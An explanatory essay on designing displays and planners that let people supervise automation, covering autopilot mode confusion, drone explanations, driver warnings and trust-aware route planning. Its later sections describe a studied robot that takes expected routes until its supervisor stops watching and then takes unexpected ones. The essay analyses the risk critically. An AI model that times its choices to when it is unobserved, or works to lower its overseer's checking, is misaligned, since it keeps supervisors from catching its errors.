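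Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture, which was apparently no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. Nothing remained to stop the climb, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet only after he intervened. The only sign that this could happen was that the word ALT had disappeared from one window of the display.

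For the mental model, Rushby assumed that a pilot expects capture to stay armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. The software found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand, and the software found a new surprise: selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture. He undid that part of the repair. The next run found that pressing the capture button a second time during levelling off would appear to cancel the capture while the aircraft continued it. After he made the button inactive in that mode, the software searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

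Two of the three surprises would have been easy to miss, and checking each repair took minutes. However, Rushby does not claim that his small model matches the real autopilot. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, likewise describes such methods as proofs about a suitably scaled model of a system. A mode that the analyst leaves out of the model can still surprise an operator.

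The same technique can test a display. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on exactly when capture was armed. If the pilot looked at the light before every action, the software found no action with an unexpected result. This shows that the light carries enough information for this design, but not that pilots would look at it, and airline crews often miss mode changes on their displays. Rushby acknowledges that his method does not account for excessive demands on attention.

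### Why did it leave?

A supervisor who asks why Drone 4 turned north usually wants to know why it did so instead of flying straight on. The display can therefore leave out anything that would have been the same on the old route, such as the drone's goal, battery level and choice of speed. "Crane on planned line, passing to the north" is enough. Winikoff tested this idea in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, using software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Answering "why this instead of that?" produced significantly shorter explanations than answering "why this?"

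Short explanations matter because a supervisor of 20 drones has little time for each drone. But a short reason can be false, and the experiments with robots suggest that a false reason can keep trust from falling when it should. A picture from the drone's camera, with the supposed crane outlined, would let her check the reason in a few more seconds. But the picture would show only what the camera can see, so it would not show her that the new path crosses Drone 5's.

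When a vehicle recommends a new destination, the choice may depend on a trade-off between several factors. In Brandt and colleagues' ground station, software ranked airports for aircraft that had to divert because of bad weather, a technical failure or a sick passenger. One version showed a table of the factors behind each recommendation and their weights, with values in units such as miles to the nearest hospital. In one medical emergency, the software ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer to the aircraft, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three miles from the airport. An operator who cared more about arrival time could change the weights and rerun the ranking.

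Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each worked two 50-minute sessions, one with these features and an electronic checklist, and one without them. Both versions gave some information about the recommended airport, such as its weather and the risks of the route. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 9:

| Statement or question | Without the features | With the features | p |
|---|---|---|---|
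| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 6.3 | 7.8 | 0.01 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 5.3 | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| They would rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.41 |

Every participant preferred the version with the extra features. Their confidence in their own decisions rose most clearly, while their willingness to follow the software without hesitation hardly changed. This may be a good result, since people who can see the factors have less need to trust a recommendation without checking it. But the ratings did not measure whether the diversions were any better, and greater confidence is no improvement if the decisions are only as good as before. Participants also received the features together, so the checklist, which they liked even more than the table of factors, may have contributed more to these results.

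How much of the reasoning a display should show is harder to settle. Wang's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, reports two experiments on simulated wilderness searches for lost people. Participants worked with software that predicted where the lost person might have gone, planned drone paths and assigned search areas. Wang varied how finely the display broke this information down.

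In the first experiment, participants felt they understood the system better as the display became more detailed, but their sense of understanding fell with the most detailed version. Trust rose with detail at first and then levelled off. Participants made their most accurate decisions with the most detailed display, but also their slowest. A designer who chose the display that supervisors found clearest would therefore have rejected the one that made them most accurate, though a faster display might be better in an emergency.

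The second experiment partly contradicts the first, because the most detailed of its fixed displays got the highest ratings for transparency and overall trust. Wang also tried a display that changed its level of detail according to the participant's current trust. Trust in that version grew about as fast as with the most detailed display, and to about the same level, without all the detail being on screen all the time. Having less on screen could help a supervisor of many drones. Building trust is a more doubtful goal, because a display that reacts only to trust will respond in the same way whether the supervisor has just seen a harmless detour or a compass failure, although the supervisor needs reassurance only after the detour.

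### What will it do next?

A line ahead of the drone can show either the path its software is currently set to follow or an extension of its present movement. Drawing both lines when a drone has left its planned route would help the supervisor distinguish a fault from a detour.

If Drone 4 has a heading error and drifts off its route, the line for its current movement points away from the plan, while the line for its intended path still follows it. This gap suggests that the drone is not following the path its software has chosen. When the drone deliberately goes around a crane, both lines leave the plan. However, the lines also agree when a bad planner chooses a dangerous route, and they briefly disagree at the start of any turn. Even so, comparing them helps the operator decide whether to suspect the drone's control or its choice of route.

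Two extra lines for each of 20 drones would make the map unreadable, so the display should show them only for a drone that the operator selects or that has left its plan. Lines also make a drone's movement look more certain than it is. If a drone may have to wait for a gap in traffic, the display should show a range of arrival times, such as 10:04 to 10:07.

The next change may be in mode instead of position. In the earlier example, a countdown such as "returns home in 40 s" would warn the supervisor before Drone 4 stopped responding to Resume. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested warnings of this kind with 40 drivers in a simulator. The car steered and kept its distance by itself while the driver supervised. In sharp bends, or where the road markings had worn away, the automatic steering stopped but the speed control continued,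 so drivers had to know which part of the driving to take over.

One group had a basic screen that showed which functions were on. The other group's screen also had a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the automation approached its limits, and a message that gave the cause and what to do. Falling notes and jerks of the steering wheel then signaled that a function had stopped. Drivers came once a week for three weeks. The first and last sessions each included a half-hour test with 20 events, four of which stopped some of the automation.

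| Measure | Basic screen | Screen, sound and steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the automation has a limit in bends (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Knowing that it has a limit in traffic jams (0 to 10) | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Distance from the lane's centre after it stopped in fog | 0.43 m | 0.29 m |
| Workload (0 to 60) | 16.2 | 21.6 |
| Median rise in trust from first test to last (1 to 10 scale) | 0 | 1 |

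All these differences were significant. (One passage of the paper reverses the figures for fog, but the paper's table and conclusion agree with those above.) The warnings did not significantly improve driving in the other three situations. Before bends, they also drew drivers' eyes to the instruments. Drivers with the warnings spent about five times as large a share of their time looking there as drivers without them. (The paper's text and table give different percentages, but the ratio is about the same in both.)

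Drivers' knowledge improved only in the situations with longer warnings. The warning was on screen for 20 seconds before bends and 8 seconds before traffic jams, but only 3 seconds before fog and worn markings. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers had no time to read the 3-second warnings. In fog, these drivers looked at the instruments no more than the other group did but still steered better, perhaps because they noticed the coloured cloud in their peripheral vision. If so, people can act on a simple signal within seconds but need longer to take in a reason. For a drone that is about to turn, the designer could show a colour at once and leave the text on screen until the supervisor has had time to read it.

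The warnings failed at one of their main purposes. After the last test, drivers still had little idea whether the speed control stopped in sharp bends. On a scale where 10 was the correct answer and 5 was the midpoint, drivers with the warnings averaged 5.1 and drivers without them averaged 6.0. They had learned that something would happen in a bend, but not which function it would affect.

It is also unclear whether the warnings improved trust calibration. Both groups had the same automation, and trust rose more among drivers who received the warnings. Some of that rise could be justified, because a driver can rely more on automation that warns her before it stops. But these drivers controlled the car better only in fog, so they may have come to trust the automation a little more than their performance as its backup justified.

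### Taking the expected route or explaining a faster one

So far, the vehicle has chosen its path and the display has had to account for it. Planning software can also consider the supervisor's expectations when it chooses the path. It then needs two maps, one of the world as the robot's sensors and data describe it, and one of what the supervisor probably believes. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, measure how far a plan departs from what she expects, often by how much worse it looks on her map than the plan she would have chosen. The planner can then minimise:

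score = route time + weight × difference from the expected route

Suppose the expected route takes 12 minutes, and the robot's map includes a new bridge that makes a 9-minute route possible. The supervisor's map lacks the bridge, so on that map the second route would take 16 minutes, 4 more than the expected route. With a weight of 0.5 on that difference, the faster route scores 9 + (0.5 × 4) = 11, which is lower than the expected route's 12, so the robot takes the faster route. With a weight of 1, the faster route scores 13, and the robot takes the expected route.

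The weight should reflect the time lost to a surprise. Suppose a needless intervention wastes 10 minutes, and the supervisor has a 40% chance of intervening if the robot changes route silently. The surprise then loses 4 minutes on average, which corresponds to a weight of 1. The robot could instead spend half a minute explaining the bridge to her, which would cut the chance of an intervention to 10%.

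| Choice | Route | Explanation | Interventions, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected route | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Faster route, silently | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 minutes |
| Faster route, explained | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.5 minutes |

The explanation corrects the operator's map, so the route no longer looks strange to her. This requires the planner to anticipate what will surprise her. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* that most explanation systems wait for a question. They propose that the machine should predict what will surprise people and explain it before sound behaviour looks faulty and erodes trust. Explaining early has some experimental support. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot system that predicted and explained problems in advance with one that explained failures afterwards. People trusted the first system more and rated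 its explanations as more timely and easier to understand.

Explaining every route change in advance would not work for a large fleet. If each of 20 drones changed route once every 10 minutes, half-minute explanations would fill all of the supervisor's time. The planner should save explanations for changes likely to provoke an intervention. If an explanation always cuts the chance of intervention to a quarter of what it was, as in the example, it is worth half a minute only when the original chance is above about 7%.

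Zahedi and Sreedharan add trust to the calculation. Their model divides the supervisor's trust into levels, each with its own probability that she watches the robot. When the robot does what she expects, her trust rises by one level. If it does something unexpected while she watches, her trust may fall. If she is not watching, she learns only that the robot finished the job, and her trust rises anyway. The robot plans several tasks ahead, so it may build trust by taking a slow, expected route now so that it can take faster ones later.

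In one experiment, 79 people, mostly students, each supervised a simulated robot for 10 rounds. In every round, they could either watch the robot and stop it if they chose, or label images for extra points and risk a penalty if it failed. Their map differed from the robot's, so the robot's best route often looked impossible to them. The trust-aware robot took the route they expected while trust was in the lower half of the scale, and its best route once trust was in the upper half. By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 for this robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the two routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took its best route. Trust rose somewhat faster for a robot that always took the expected route than for the trust-aware robot.

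Participants trusted the cheapest-route robot too little, since its map was right and theirs was wrong. The experiment did not test the alternative of showing them the robot's map.

The trust-aware robot also had a far lower total cost: 156, against 3,170 for the robot that always did as expected. Most of that gap comes from how the researchers built the tasks. Participants' trust determined which of four tasks the robot got next. In the first three, the expected route cost 2, 6 or 9 units more than the cheapest. In the fourth, which went to the robots that people trusted most, the expected route cost 500 and the cheapest cost 19, because the expected route required clearing rubble. The result shows that always taking the expected route can greatly increase the total cost when the supervisor's map is badly wrong, but it doesn't show how large the saving would typically be.

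### When the robot may be wrong

The trust-aware robot waits to take unexpected paths until its supervisor has mostly stopped watching. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's data, people watched in an estimated 72% of rounds at the lowest level of trust and 23% at the highest. Waiting is efficient if the robot's map is correct, as the model assumes. If the map is wrong, the supervisor will probably miss the mistake.

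The earlier example changes quickly once the robot can be wrong. Suppose the new bridge may be closed, and that the robot loses 40 minutes if it arrives there and nobody has stopped it. An intervention still costs 10 minutes, but it now prevents the larger loss if the bridge is closed. Assume that the expected route is safe, and that a silent change or a plain explanation gives the supervisor no way to tell whether the robot is right. She then intervenes 40% or 10% of the time in either case. With q for the chance that the bridge is closed, the average costs are:

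silent change = 9 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40q = 13 + 24q

plain explanation = 9.5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 40q = 10.5 + 36q

The plain explanation gets worse faster as q rises, because it leads her to skip interventions she ought to make. If the robot also shows her a recent picture of the bridge, she still intervenes 10% of the time when the bridge is open, but 80% of the time when it is closed, and the average cost becomes 10.5 + 15q.

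| Chance that the bridge is closed | Expected route | Silent change | Plain explanation | Explanation she can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 13 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 12 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| 20% | 12 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 13.5 |

With a plain explanation, the faster route is worthwhile only until the chance of a closed bridge passes about 4%. An explanation the operator can check raises that limit to 10%. Above the limit, the robot should take the route she expects or ask her before changing it.

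Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a similar correction. A planner whose map is uncertain could assign a large penalty to failures that happen while nobody is watching, which would stop it from building complete trust where the supervisor should keep checking. The correction depends on a realistic estimate of that uncertainty. If the planner puts the chance of a closed bridge at 2% when it is really 10%, it will calculate that a plain explanation lowers the average time to 11.2 minutes. The true average will be 14.1 minutes, about two minutes longer than the route the supervisor expected.
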